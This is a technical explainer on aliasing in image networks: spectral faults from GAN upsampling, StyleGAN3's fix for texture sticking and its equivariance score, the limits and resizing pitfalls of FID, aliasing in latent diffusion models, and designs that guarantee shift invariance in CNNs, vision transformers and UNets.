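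In all 15 experiments with inserted zeros, the generated faces had too much power at the highest frequencies. In 22 of the 24 experiments with nearest-neighbor or bilinear interpolation, the spectrum fell off much as it does in photographs. A published detector based on the highest frequencies detected between 68% and nearly 100% of the faces from generators with inserted zeros, and fewer than 1% of those from generators with interpolation. In StarGAN, which works at a higher resolution, bilinear interpolation corrected the spectrum but nearest-neighbor interpolation did not.

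Chandrasegaran and colleagues judged the spectra by eye and did not claim that their change always works. But a few clear counterexamples are enough to refute the claim that convolutional generators cannot produce the right amount of high-frequency power. Durall and colleagues had proposed adding the spectral loss term as a remedy for GANs, but their published code also replaced the last transposed convolution with nearest-neighbor interpolation and three 5 × 5 layers. Chandrasegaran and colleagues found that this replacement corrected the spectrum even without the loss term.

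Their result does not cover every kind of trace. The spots at 1/4 and 3/4 of the width come from the second-to-last doubling, and bilinear interpolation in the last step only halves their strength. A curve that averages over all directions can also hide isolated spots.

Their FID scores show that FID depends little on the spectrum. The table compares three ways of building the last step, each followed by one layer of 5 × 5 filters. Lower scores are better.

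| Last upsampling step | Highest frequencies | DCGAN | LSGAN | WGAN-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted zeros | Too strong | 69.1 | 60.3 | 47.7 |
| Nearest-neighbor | Close to photographs | 87.5 | 70.7 | 48.7 |
| Bilinear | Close to photographs | 84.7 | 78.7 | 52.2 |

The version with the wrong spectrum has the best FID for all three GANs, and in 11 of the 12 such comparisons that the experiments allow. Inserting zeros doesn't by itself improve FID, since the original networks, which insert zeros but use 4 × 4 filters, scored worse than the versions in the top row. Still, a developer who chose among these designs by FID would nearly always have chosen one with the spectral fault, much as developers choosing by accuracy had chosen max-pooling without a blur.

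Chandrasegaran and colleagues showed that the fault disappears when a different layer is used. In *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, Schwarz, Liao and Geiger examined whether a generator could also learn to avoid the fault with the usual layer. They tested the generator without a discriminator, by training it to reproduce ten images. Some of these were artificial, with equally strong peaks at a low and a high frequency.

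With bilinear interpolation, the generator learned the low frequency first and never matched the high one properly. With inserted zeros, it learned both at about the same speed but added unwanted power at the very highest frequencies. Schwarz and colleagues then added a loss on the logarithm of the spectrum, and the unwanted peak disappeared. The generator's filters could therefore compensate for the inserted zeros, but the pixel error had barely penalized the unwanted power.

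The mathematics of squared error explains why. Summing squared errors over all pixels gives the same result, apart from a constant factor, as summing them over all frequencies. If one frequency is a hundred times weaker than another, leaving it out entirely adds no more to the total than a 1% error in the stronger one. Taking the logarithm of each frequency's strength before computing the error makes equal relative errors count equally.

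A GAN's generator learns from the discriminator instead of from a pixel error of this kind. Schwarz and colleagues therefore also tested the discriminator alone, using its feedback to adjust the pixels of ten images directly. In the artificial images, this corrected the high-frequency peak as quickly as the low-frequency one. The discriminator had trouble with weak frequencies, whether high or low. High frequencies are weak in photographs, which makes the discriminator seem insensitive to high frequencies in general.

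These experiments suggest that the architecture favors the error without forcing it, and that the training objective does little to correct it. The upsampling method determines which error is likely, but whether training removes it depends on the loss. A single short filter cannot remove the duplicates, but a generator has many filters, and they can compensate under a suitable loss. Extra capacity is not enough by itself, since Chandrasegaran and colleagues still found the excess with three 5 × 5 layers after the inserted zeros and an ordinary GAN loss.

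The architecture still matters under this view. The spectral loss helped bilinear interpolation less than it helped zero insertion, perhaps because a filter can remove surplus power more easily than it can restore missing detail. But upsampling doesn't explain every case. StyleGAN2 uses bilinear interpolation, which should produce too little high-frequency power, yet its spectrum has a peak at the highest frequencies. *Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (2023) reports that diffusion models, which train without a discriminator, also fail to reproduce high frequencies exactly.

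Finding a suitable loss for a full-scale GAN was difficult. Frank and colleagues tried both a penalty on the spectrum and a second discriminator that received frequencies instead of pixels. These additions had no effect when given a small weight and made training collapse when given a large one. Schwarz and colleagues had more success with a second discriminator that received only the spectrum averaged over all directions. They added it to trained StyleGAN2 networks, continued training, and measured how often a classifier could tell from an image's high frequencies whether it was real or generated. An accuracy of 50% would mean the classifier could only guess.

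| StyleGAN2 trained on | Classifier accuracy, before and after | FID, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 92% → 80% | 6.5 → 8.4 |
| Dogs | 92% → 66% | 7.4 → 12.1 |
| Faces | 99% → 94% | 2.8 → 3.1 |

In all three cases, the spectrum improved but FID became worse. The worse FID may partly reflect a real loss of image quality, because images with the same averaged spectrum can look very different. The second discriminator had also made the pictures visibly worse in the tests with ten images. Before the extra training, StyleGAN2's faces had the best FID of the three sets but were also the easiest to identify as generated.

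## 2021: An image generator is rebuilt and its standard score hardly moves

A single face from StyleGAN2 can look entirely convincing, but a video of that face turning often does not. To make the video, researchers change the generator's input, a list of random numbers called the latent code, in small steps and generate an image at each step. The head turns, but much of the hair and skin texture stays at the same pixels. The same happens to animal fur and to brushstrokes in generated paintings. Karras and colleagues call this texture sticking. They traced it to aliasing and other leaks of pixel coordinates inside the generator, which they rebuilt as StyleGAN3.

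They also found two ways to show the fault in a still picture. The first averages many images generated from nearly identical latent codes. If all the details of a cat's face move together, the average should be evenly blurred, but in StyleGAN2's average the fur remains sharp. The second takes the same short column of pixels from every frame of the film and places the columns side by side. Moving hairs should appear as wavering lines, but StyleGAN2's mostly appear as horizontal streaks.

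### How a generator can know where a pixel is

A convolution applies the same weights everywhere, so in theory it has no information about absolute position. Texture can stick to pixels only if something else in the network supplies their coordinates. Karras and colleagues list several sources of this positional information.

The image border is one of them, and two groups had already studied it in classifiers. Most networks surround a feature map with zeros before each convolution to keep it from shrinking. For example, a three-weight filter can shift a row of pixels one place to the left. If the row contains one bright pixel with value 1 and the rest are 0, the largest value in the output is 0 when the bright pixel starts in the first position, because it moves off the edge, and 1 when it starts anywhere else. The result depends on the pixel's position even though the filter is the same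 at every position.

Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that networks learn such filters in training. A network with one layer and a single 5 × 5 filter learned to tell perfectly whether a patch was at the top left or the bottom right of an image. In a harder test, they pasted small ImageNet photographs into one of the two corners of a black square and surrounded the square with increasingly wide black borders. ResNet-18 still identified the corner when the border was 128 pixels wide. In the usual 224-pixel input, no pixel is more than 112 pixels from an edge, so position can leak into every part of the picture. Networks with random filters succeeded only fairly close to the edge. Filters trained on ImageNet worked further in, so training on object labels had extended the leak even though the labels did not include position.

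In the same year, *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (Islam, Jia and Bruce, 2020) showed that positions can be read directly out of trained classifiers. The researchers froze the classifier and trained one small convolution on its feature maps to draw a picture that brightens steadily from left to right, whatever the input shows. On ordinary photographs, the drawn and the correct picture had a rank correlation of 0.93 with features from a ResNet and 0.74 with features from VGG. Without a classifier's features, the correlation was 0.01. The ResNet's result rose to 0.99 on blank white images, which contain no clue to position. A follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), confirmed that zero padding leads networks to encode position and that they do not encode it without padding.

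In StyleGAN2's 4 × 4 starting grid, 12 of the 16 cells touch the border. Unlike classifiers, the generator can also get coordinates from a grid of random numbers that it adds after each convolution. The numbers are meant to supply incidental detail, such as the exact placement of hairs, but they are tied to pixel positions and do not move with the face.

The remaining source of positional information is aliasing. When a layer doubles the resolution by copying each value into a pair, a later filter can detect which member of the pair a pixel is by comparing it with its two neighbors. The first member equals the pixel on its right, and the second equals the pixel on its left. This gives one binary digit of the position. Each doubling adds a digit, so the six doublings from 4 to 256 pixels give six digits, enough to identify a pixel's place among the 64 produced from each starting column. Bilinear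 interpolation weakens this signal but does not remove it. Nonlinearities add to the problem because the aliased frequencies they create depend on where the samples fall.

Karras and colleagues argue that training amplifies even a slight leak and combines it over several scales into textures fixed to the screen. They didn't measure the amplification directly, but the strength of the filters they needed is good evidence for it. Those filters had to reduce the leak by more than 100 decibels, to less than a hundred-thousandth. The five-pixel blur that Richard Zhang had used in classifiers reduces a wave of 0.4 cycles per pixel by 40 decibels, to about a hundredth, which might well be enough if the network didn't amplify the leak.

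StyleGAN2's training objective included path length regularization, which favored the fault. This term penalizes changes in the image as the latent code moves, and the image changes less when fur stays in place than when it moves with the head.

### Feature maps as continuous signals

In their redesign, Karras and colleagues treat each feature map as a continuous signal and the grid of samples only as a way to store it. By the sampling theorem, the grid describes exactly one continuous signal without frequencies above the Nyquist limit, so moving the signal by a third of a pixel has a precise meaning. When a layer's input signal moves, its output signal must move with it, and the output must not contain frequencies that its grid cannot represent.

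Convolution meets both. ReLU meets the first, since it acts on every point of a continuous signal in the same way, but it breaks the second, so the network has to filter its result before storing it in the grid again. They changed StyleGAN2 in steps and labeled the versions with letters:

- **B.** A set of fixed waves (Fourier features) replaces the learned 4 × 4 starting grid. Waves extend beyond the picture and can shift by any amount.
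- **C.** The noise inputs go.
- **D.** So do several training aids and shortcuts between layers, including path length regularization.
- **E.** Each feature map gets a margin of 10 extra pixels, which keeps the border away from the picture. A filter spanning six input pixels, close to the ideal low-pass filter, replaces bilinear interpolation.
- **F.** Every nonlinearity now sits between an upsampling and a downsampling step, each by a factor of two.
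- **G.** The filters cut off earlier. No practical filter drops from full strength to zero at once. If the middle of its slope lies at the Nyquist limit, frequencies just above the limit keep half their strength and alias. Moving the whole slope below the limit weakens them by 40 decibels instead of 6 in one example. Only the last layers keep the higher cutoff, because the finished picture needs its fine detail.
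- **H.** The latent code can shift and rotate the starting waves.
- **T.** Each layer gets its own cutoff and slope. The coarsest layers carry strong frequencies near their limit, and the attenuation in the first one rises from 42 to 480 decibels.
- **R.** The network also becomes equivariant to rotation, through 1 × 1 filters and circular low-pass filters.

### Measuring whether detail follows the shift

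To check each step, Karras and colleagues shifted the generator's input and compared the result with a shifted copy of the original output. Let z₀ be the starting waves, w a random latent code after a first stage of processing, g the generator, and t a shift by a random whole number of pixels, up to an eighth of the image width in each direction. Then

EQ-T = 10 · log₁₀( I² / E[ ( g(t[z₀]; w) − t[g(z₀; w)] )² ] ),

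where the average E runs over 50,000 random choices of w and t, over the color channels, and over the pixels that both images contain. I is the range of the pixel values, which is 2 because they run from −1 to 1. An exactly equivariant generator has an error of zero and an infinite score. They describe results above about 50 decibels as high quality.

The table gives FID and EQ-T for generators trained on 256-pixel photographs of faces. The last column converts EQ-T into the typical (root mean square) error of a pixel on a scale of 0 to 255. Version A has no EQ-T because its learned starting grid cannot shift exactly.

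| Version | FID (lower is better) | EQ-T in dB (higher is better) | Typical pixel error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: StyleGAN2 | 5.14 | – | – |
| B: Fourier features | 4.79 | 16.23 | 39 |
| C: no noise inputs | 4.54 | 15.81 | 41 |
| D: simplified generator | 5.21 | 19.47 | 27 |
| E: borders and upsampling | 6.02 | 24.62 | 15 |
| F: filtered nonlinearities | 6.35 | 30.60 | 7.5 |
| G: lower cutoffs | 4.78 | 43.90 | 1.6 |
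| H: movable starting waves | 4.64 | 45.20 | 1.4 |
| T: separate filters per layer | 4.62 | 63.01 | 0.18 |
| R: rotation | 4.50 | 66.65 | 0.12 |

From C to F, the error under shifts falls to less than a fifth, while FID gets worse at every step, from 4.54 to 6.35. A developer who kept only changes that improved FID would have stopped at C, with the noise gone and nearly all of the sticking still there. Step D, which mostly removes training aids, accounts for about a third of the worsening in FID. Steps E and F, which consist entirely of better signal processing, account for the rest. Karras and colleagues suspect that step E hurt FID because it began to restrict what the feature maps can contain.

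FID recovers in version G, but the lower cutoffs may not be the only cause, since the same step also changed the number of feature maps in each layer. In version T, halving the number of feature maps worsened FID from 4.62 to 7.43 and doubling it improved FID to 3.80, yet EQ-T stayed between 63 and 67 decibels.

Other changes lowered EQ-T sharply but had little effect on FID. Putting the noise inputs back into version T lowered EQ-T from 63.0 to 24.5 decibels and worsened FID by only 0.34. Returning to the same filter rules for all layers lowered EQ-T by 18 decibels and worsened FID by 0.02. Removing the extra resampling around the nonlinearities from version R lowered EQ-T from 66.7 to 40.0 decibels, but FID improved slightly, to 4.38, and the running time fell by 35%. Someone tuning the finished design for FID and speed would therefore have removed this resampling, even though it protects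 against aliasing.

EQ-T isn't a sufficient score either, because a generator that always produces a plain gray square gets a perfect one. When the team restored path length regularization, version R's EQ-T rose to 71.6 decibels, but its FID worsened to 5.98. They suspect that the images had simply become blurrier.

On six datasets at higher resolutions, version T reached 59 to 65 decibels, compared with 14 to 19 for StyleGAN2 with Fourier features, and their FIDs differed by at most about 0.7. The old generator had the best FID on FFHQ, at 2.70, against 2.79 for T and 3.07 for R. FFHQ is a collection of faces cropped so that the features always lie in nearly the same place, and tying detail to pixels does little harm in such pictures. On these faces, T took 42% more computing time to train than the old generator, and R took 103% more. The new generators still do not move the teeth correctly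 when a head turns. Karras and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator, which they had not changed and which may have learned to give higher scores to images with front teeth at particular pixels.

### How FID works

FID stands for Fréchet Inception Distance. Its computation has five steps:

1. Generate a large set of images, usually 50,000, and collect the real images for comparison.
2. Resize every image to 299 × 299 pixels, the input size of the classifier Inception-v3.
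3. Run Inception on each image and keep the 2,048 numbers, or features, from a layer near the end.
4. For each set, compute the average of every feature and the covariance of every pair of features, which measures how they vary together.
5. Treat each set as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with this average and covariance, and compute the distance between the two.

With averages μ and μ̂ and covariance matrices Σ and Σ̂, the distance is

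FID = ‖μ − μ̂‖² + Tr( Σ + Σ̂ − 2(ΣΣ̂)^½ ),

where Tr adds up the entries on the diagonal. With only one feature, this would reduce to (μ − μ̂)² + (σ − σ̂)², where σ and σ̂ are the standard deviations. If the real images had an average of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and the generated ones 2.5 and 1.2, the result would be 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29.

FID is computed from the 50,000 generated images as an unordered set, so it doesn't depend on which latent code produced which image. But texture sticking is a relation between images from neighboring latent codes. Reassigning the same images to different codes could completely change videos made with the generator without changing its FID. The same is true of any score that compares sets of still images, however good its features are.

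Sticking may leave an indirect trace in the set of images, for instance if hairs fall on certain pixels more often than in photographs. But FID could register that only as far as it changes the averages or covariances of Inception's features, and these can match even when the images look nothing alike. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) started with 512 images of random noise and adjusted them until their feature averages and covariances were close to those of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, while 512 real photographs that were not in the reference set scored worse, at 58.6. Both figures are high because the samples are small. Chen also proves that for any distribution that varies at all, a different one exists with the same average and covariance, so a score based only on these two cannot distinguish them.

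### Aliasing inside the score

Step 2 also subsamples the image. In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) found that two widely used FID programs did this without adequate filtering. When an image 1,024 pixels wide is shrunk to 299, each new pixel replaces about 12 old ones. A proper filter widens with the reduction so that it uses all of them. The two programs, one based on PyTorch and the other on TensorFlow, used a bilinear filter of fixed width, which blends only four.

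To measure the effect, Parmar and colleagues resized one set of real faces in two ways and computed the FID between the results. The score should have been close to zero, since both sets held the same photographs. It was 0.64 between two filters that widen properly, 4.3 between a proper filter and the fixed-width ones, and 7.4 between a proper filter and no filter at all. StyleGAN2's faces, resized properly, had an FID of 2.98 against the real ones, so using a fixed-width filter or none changed the score more than replacing real faces with generated ones.

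Improper resizing can raise or lower the score. If a researcher resizes the real images properly and the generated ones with a fixed-width filter, StyleGAN2's score rises from 2.98 to 7.45. If both sets go through the fixed-width filter, the score falls to 2.75, and if neither set is filtered, it falls to 2.68. The same happened with paintings, cats and dogs. Parmar and colleagues conclude that proper filtering makes FID more sensitive to real differences, so aliasing in the score makes the generator look better than it is.

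Aliasing in the training images had a similar effect. StyleGAN2 reached an average FID of 5.13 when trained on faces shrunk to 256 pixels with PyTorch's fixed-width filter, and 6.21 when trained on properly filtered ones. Properly filtered images keep more of the original detail, which may make them harder to imitate. StyleGAN3, by contrast, has trouble with badly filtered images, because a generator whose output moves smoothly cannot easily reproduce jagged edges that depend on the pixel grid. Karras and colleagues had to rebuild a dataset of animal faces with better resizing before their models would train reliably on it.

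These scores varied by 0.1 to 0.2 across three training runs in each condition. This is a rough guide to how much chance could affect the scores in the table of StyleGAN3's versions, which also used 256-pixel faces. The rise of 1.14 from D to F is far too large to be chance, but the difference of 0.12 between version R with and without the extra resampling could be. The shrinking problem in step 2 doesn't affect the table, since 256-pixel images are enlarged to 299 pixels.

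JPEG compression also affects FID. Real 256-pixel faces saved as JPEGs at a common quality setting had an FID of about 21 against the uncompressed originals, though people can hardly tell the two apart. For a church generator trained on JPEG photographs, compressing the finished images improved FID from 4.00 to 3.48. FID therefore responds strongly to some changes that people can barely see, but not at all to hair that stays behind when the head moves.

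Recent generators of faces often differed by less than 1 in FID, so such effects can change their ranking. Parmar and colleagues found cases where the resizing function determined which training method, or which stage of a training run, scored best. They released a corrected program and recommended it as a common standard.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

FID has outlasted the generators it was made for. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh et al., 2026) calls it "arguably the most widely used evaluation metric", and *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng et al., 2026) describes it as the de facto standard for academic benchmarks. But it no longer separates generated images from real ones. On ImageNet, 50,000 real validation photographs have an FID of 1.68 against the training photographs, and many recent generators score below that.

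Yang and colleagues trained generators to minimize FID itself, and one of them reached a score of 0.72. By FID, its images are closer to the training photographs than other real photographs are. In a separate comparison, people still preferred real photographs to the output of the best generator tested. *AdvFD*, another paper from 2026, builds on the same idea by adding to the training loss a set of features that changes along with the generator. When a score is used as the training loss, any requirement the score leaves out is also left out of training.

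Several newer scores address particular weaknesses of FID. For each of six feature extractors, Yang and colleagues divide the generated images' distance by the distance for real validation photographs, then average the results, so that 1 means "as close as real images". Their best generator at the standard resolution scores 1.89, which leaves room for improvement. Precision measures realism as the share of generated images that lie near real ones, and recall measures variety as the share of real images that lie near generated ones. Vashist and colleagues showed that both can stay at a perfect 1.00 while noise visibly damages the pictures, and proposed measuring the distance from each image to its nearest neighbor in the other set. Chen adds a statistical test and a sign that shows whether the generated images vary too little or too much.

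All of these take two sets of still images as input, so none of them would reliably catch texture sticking. A test for it has to change the generator's input in a controlled way and compare the outputs, as EQ-T does, so the tester needs access to that input.

### Texture sticking in diffusion models

The fault returned in diffusion models, a newer kind of generator that starts with random noise and removes it over many steps. Stable Diffusion, a latent diffusion model, does this on a compressed grid an eighth as wide and high as the picture, and a decoder then enlarges the result. Moving the noise by an eighth of a grid cell should therefore move the picture by one pixel. *Alias-Free Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the picture often changes into a different one instead. A common remedy, described below, keeps the content stable, but textures then stay on the same pixels for several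 shifts and suddenly jump.

Karras and colleagues gave part of the explanation. When the team added StyleGAN3's kind of filtering to the compression network, the trained decoder followed shifts less exactly than an untrained one with random weights (24.6 decibels compared with 29.0). They take this to mean that training amplifies whatever aliasing the filters let through. But the trained network had started from Stable Diffusion's weights, not random ones, so this isn't a clean before-and-after test. And the encoder showed no such drop.

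Two further causes are specific to this kind of model. First, errors accumulate because the same network runs at every denoising step. Second, the network contains self-attention layers, in which each position takes a weighted mixture of information from all the others. When the picture shifts, some content leaves the frame and new content enters, so the mixture changes everywhere. The remedy is to have the network use information from the original picture when it processes the shifted one. This keeps the two consistent, but only relative to a chosen reference picture.

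Because filters alone did not suffice, the team added shift equivariance to the training loss. For a network f that enlarges its input k times, and a shift T by a distance Δ, the extra term is

L = ‖ f(T_Δ(x)) − T_kΔ(f(x)) ‖²,

which is the error that EQ-T measures, turned into something to minimize. The table shows the results for faces. The shift score is a relative of EQ-T, but the figures are not comparable with StyleGAN3's because the procedure differs.

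| Version | FID | Shift score in dB |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model with shared attention | 14.91 | 21.69 |
| Filtered layers, no extra loss | 14.28 | 14.15 |
| Filtered layers, extra loss and shared attention in training | 19.05 | 28.06 |
| The same network, untrained | – | 29.68 |

The version with the best FID has the worst shift score, and vice versa. The paper's introduction says that the extra loss reduces aliasing "without sacrificing performance", which fits the compression network, whose picture quality barely changed, better than the complete generator. The shift score is also flawed here, because the standard model gets 21.7 decibels, more than the filtered version without the extra loss, even though the standard model's pictures deteriorate badly when the shift is a fraction of a grid cell.

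After the team retrained Stable Diffusion in this way, it followed the motion between neighboring video frames more closely, at 26.1 decibels instead of 22.0, and edited videos flickered less. But the new loss depended on the new layers. When a model used the loss without the filtering and shared attention in the denoising network, its shift score reached 26.0 decibels, but its FID rose to 39.1.

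## 2020 to 2026: Networks are built to be invariant by design

Blurs, filtered nonlinearities and extra loss terms made networks more stable under shifts, but none guaranteed that the prediction would stay the same. Since 2020, researchers have built networks that provably give the same prediction for every shift in a defined set. Some select which samples to keep based on the feature map's content, and others remove aliasing from every layer. Both designs need extra computation. Large networks trained on a lot of data also become fairly stable without a guarantee, so it isn't obvious when one is worth having.

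### Choosing the sampling grid from the content

A layer with stride 2 normally keeps the values at even positions. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) pointed out in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* that the odd positions would work just as well. Their method, adaptive polyphase sampling, computes the norm of each half (the square root of the sum of its squared values) and keeps the half with the larger norm.

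The table applies this to a row of eight values that wraps around at the end, with positions counted from 0. Averaging each pair of neighbouring values gives a simple approximation of the half-pixel shift.

| Shift | Row | Even half | Odd half | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 2, 5, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 5, 0, 0 (norm 5) | 2, 1, 0, 0 (norm 2.2) | 0, 5, 0, 0 |
| One pixel | 0, 0, 2, 5, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 1, 0 (norm 2.2) | 0, 5, 0, 0 (norm 5) | 0, 5, 0, 0 |
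| Two pixels | 0, 0, 0, 2, 5, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 5, 0 (norm 5) | 0, 2, 1, 0 (norm 2.2) | 0, 0, 5, 0 |
| Half a pixel | 0, 1, 3.5, 3, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 3.5, 0.5, 0 (norm 3.5) | 1, 3, 0, 0 (norm 3.2) | 0, 3.5, 0.5, 0 |

A whole-pixel shift only swaps the two halves and may move their values by one place. The norm does not depend on the order of the values, so the layer always keeps the same values. ReLU then acts on identical numbers, later layers receive the same map or a shifted copy of it, and the average over the last map is exactly the same. A half-pixel shift produces values that were in neither half, so choosing either half cannot recover the original values. Here the sum falls from 5 to 4.

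With stride 2, an image can be sampled on four grids instead of two halves, and all the feature maps in a layer must use the same grid. The choice fails only when two grids have equal norms. On ImageNet, such ties changed the prediction for 2 of the 50,000 validation images in one version of the network and for 10 in another.

Keeping the grid with the *smallest* norm gave almost the same accuracy. More generally, Gabot, Lim and colleagues (2025) state in *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* that the layer may rate each grid with any function whose value stays the same when its input shifts, including a small trained network. In networks that output an image, each upsampling layer must also put the values back on the grid from which the matching downsampling layer took them. Gabot and colleagues use this method on radar images, whose pixels are complex numbers.

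Chaman and Dokmanić trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without shifted copies of the images. The adaptive grid raised consistency from 90.9% to 100% and accuracy from 92.0% to 94.0%. A five-pixel blur reached 98.2% consistency and 94.3% accuracy. On ImageNet, the adaptive grid raised consistency from 80.4% to 100%, compared with 87.9% for the blur. The network with the adaptive grid was fully consistent even before training, as expected if the property comes from the layers. It also stayed fully consistent on upside-down photographs, although it labelled only 45% of them correctly. The consistency of the blurred network fell to 89.2% on those photographs.

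The gain in accuracy disappeared when Chaman and Dokmanić trained on shifted copies of the images, as developers usually do. ResNet-18 scored 94.3% with ordinary layers and 94.6% with an adaptive grid and a three-pixel blur, while ResNet-50 scored 94.8% and 94.4%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. A developer looking only at ordinary benchmark scores would therefore have no reason to choose the network with guaranteed shift invariance, even though the ordinary networks still changed their answers for about 2% of pairs of shifted copies.

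The adaptive grid can make a network invariant to whole-pixel shifts without removing aliasing. The samples it keeps can still contain false low frequencies, but those frequencies are the same wherever the object is.

Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak (2026), in *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*, downsample a feature map using the position of its largest value instead of choosing between grids. Their layer centres a set of smooth, wave-like functions on this value, represents the map as a combination of these functions, and rebuilds it at a lower resolution. When the map shifts, the largest value moves with it, so the representation stays the same. Unlike the adaptive grid, this layer returns the map in a fixed position. This suits classification but discards the location that a network needs to trace an outline.

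Singh and colleagues measured 100% consistency on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. On CIFAR-10, their ResNet-18 reached 95.5% accuracy, compared with 94.5% for the adaptive grid. Their accuracy figures for the older methods match, to two decimals, those Chaman and Dokmanić had published, so differences in training may explain part of this lead. They timed the new layer at 2.71 milliseconds, the adaptive grid at 2.56 and max-pooling at 0.27. They describe the layer as invariant to arbitrary shifts, but their proof covers only whole-pixel shifts that wrap around.

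### Removing aliasing from every layer

When a camera moves, the picture rarely shifts by a whole number of pixels. Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023), in *Alias-Free Convnets*, therefore set out to guarantee invariance to fractions of a pixel as well. Like the designers of StyleGAN3, they treat each feature map as a continuous signal. StyleGAN3's filtered nonlinearities reduce aliasing but cannot eliminate it, because ReLU creates frequencies without an upper limit. Applied to a single wave cos θ, it gives

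ReLU(cos θ) = 1/π + ½ cos θ + (2/π) · (⅓ cos 2θ − 1/15 cos 4θ + 1/35 cos 6θ − …).

The terms become weaker but never end, so some of them lie above the Nyquist limit however finely the network samples. Squaring the same wave gives only

cos² θ = ½ + ½ cos 2θ.

Squaring a signal doubles its highest frequency, and a polynomial of degree d multiplies it by at most d, so a designer can calculate how much resolution the new frequencies need. For a square, the layer can double the resolution, which halves every frequency in cycles per sample. The input then reaches at most 0.25 and its square at most 0.5, which the finer grid can represent. A low-pass filter removes everything above 0.25 before the layer returns to the original resolution. Michaeli and colleagues prove that raising the resolution by a factor of (d + 1)/2 is enough. Some frequencies alias at this smaller factor, but they land in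 the range that the filter removes.

A polynomial without this extra room is not safe. Take a single 1 among zeros and its half-pixel-shifted version, which has two values of 0.64 with smaller ones on both sides. Their squares add up to 1 in both cases, but their cubes add up to 1 and 0.5. (Chaman and Dokmanić had stated that every whole-number power leaves such sums equal, which is true of squares but not of cubes.)

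Michaeli and colleagues rebuilt ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, along these lines. They replaced its nonlinearity, GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU), with a second-degree polynomial with learned coefficients. Their low-pass filter computes the Fourier transform of a feature map and sets frequencies above the cutoff to zero. They also had to change the normalization, which acts as another nonlinearity because it rescales each pixel by a different amount. The new version divides all of a layer's activations by the same number.

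Some of these changes lowered accuracy. ConvNeXt has no nonlinearity before its first subsampling step, so a filter there has the same effect as reducing the resolution of the photograph. This filter lowered accuracy by almost three percentage points, and adding a polynomial before it recovered most of the loss. The new normalization lowered accuracy by another 0.9 points, and at that stage the network was still only 97% consistent. It reached 100% when the extra resolution around the polynomials removed the last source of aliasing.

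The table compares the finished network with the original and with an adaptive grid on ImageNet, using shifts that wrap around. The fifth column gives the share of photographs that a network labels correctly under *every* shift on a grid of half-pixel steps.

| ConvNeXt version | Accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels | Correct under every shift | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
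| Original | 82.1% | 94.8% | 92.0% | 73.7% | 84 hours |
| Adaptive grid | 82.1% | 99.998% | 93.2% | 79.7% | 93 hours |
| Alias-free | 81.0% | 100% | 100% | 81.0% | 418 hours |

The alias-free network has the lowest accuracy in the ordinary test and the highest when an answer must stay correct under every shift. It also takes almost seven times as long as the original to classify a photograph. Faster code could reduce this time, since Karras and colleagues trained StyleGAN3 about ten times faster by combining the same kinds of operation into one program.

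### Transformers and UNets

Vision transformers need changes in different places. Cutting an image into patches is a convolution with a stride as wide as the patch, so *Alias-Free ViT* replaces it with several smaller steps, each with its own filter. Self-attention is also a problem because it compares all pairs of positions and puts the results through an exponential function, which creates frequencies with no upper limit.

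The design therefore uses cross-covariance attention, which compares channels (the transformer's feature maps) instead of positions. It multiplies two channels position by position and adds up the products. For the channels 1, 2, 0 and 3, 1, 0, the result is 3 + 2 + 0 = 5. If the image shifts by one place, the channels become 0, 1, 2 and 0, 3, 1, and the result is still 5. The same holds for shifts of a fraction of a pixel, because a shift changes the phase of both channels equally and the change cancels in the product. The layer can apply any function to these sums, including an exponential, before using them to mix the channels at each position, and its output still shifts with the image.

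Polynomials substantially lowered this network's accuracy, so Michaeli and Soudry kept GELU and gave up the exact guarantee. The larger of their two models made the same prediction after 99.4% of half-pixel shifts, compared with 89.8% for the transformer they based it on. Its accuracy was 81.8% instead of 82.0%, and training took 487 hours instead of 69.

Scanvic, Barthélemy and Tachella (2026), in *UNet-AF*, applied similar changes to the UNet, a network that shrinks an image and enlarges it again, with direct connections between layers of the same resolution. UNets are common in medical imaging, image restoration and diffusion models. The researchers trained the network to sharpen blurred photographs and measured how closely its output shifted with the input when the shift wrapped around the edges. The changes raised the score from 38 to 82 decibels, so the typical error fell from about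 3 grey levels out of 255 to about 0.02. The sharpened pictures were also slightly better, but speed fell from 2,114 images per second to 290.

Nearly all of the improvement in equivariance came with the last change. The score was only 46 decibels when every layer except ordinary max-pooling had been repaired. In the finished network, switching any one type of layer back to a version that aliases lowered the score to between 40 and 54 decibels. Even Richard Zhang's combination of a maximum and a blur gave only 47, because taking a maximum is itself a nonlinear operation.

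Polynomials failed here too. The sharpened pictures were hardly better than the blurred originals, and the shift score was only 56 decibels. The layer is free of aliasing in theory, but the proof assumes exact arithmetic. Scanvic and colleagues think that the squares amplify small rounding errors from earlier layers.

### What networks learn without a guarantee

Ordinary networks classify images well despite aliasing, and *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2021) investigated how. A convolution can act as a low-pass filter, so training could in principle produce the blur needed to prevent aliasing. Ribeiro and Schön examined a trained ResNet34 at all seven points where it subsamples. They checked which frequencies on the finer grid contributed noticeably to each frequency on the coarser one, using a threshold of a tenth of the strongest component. About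 half of the components were aliased, and most of those were mixtures of several frequencies. The exact share depends on the threshold, but training had clearly not produced filters that prevent aliasing.

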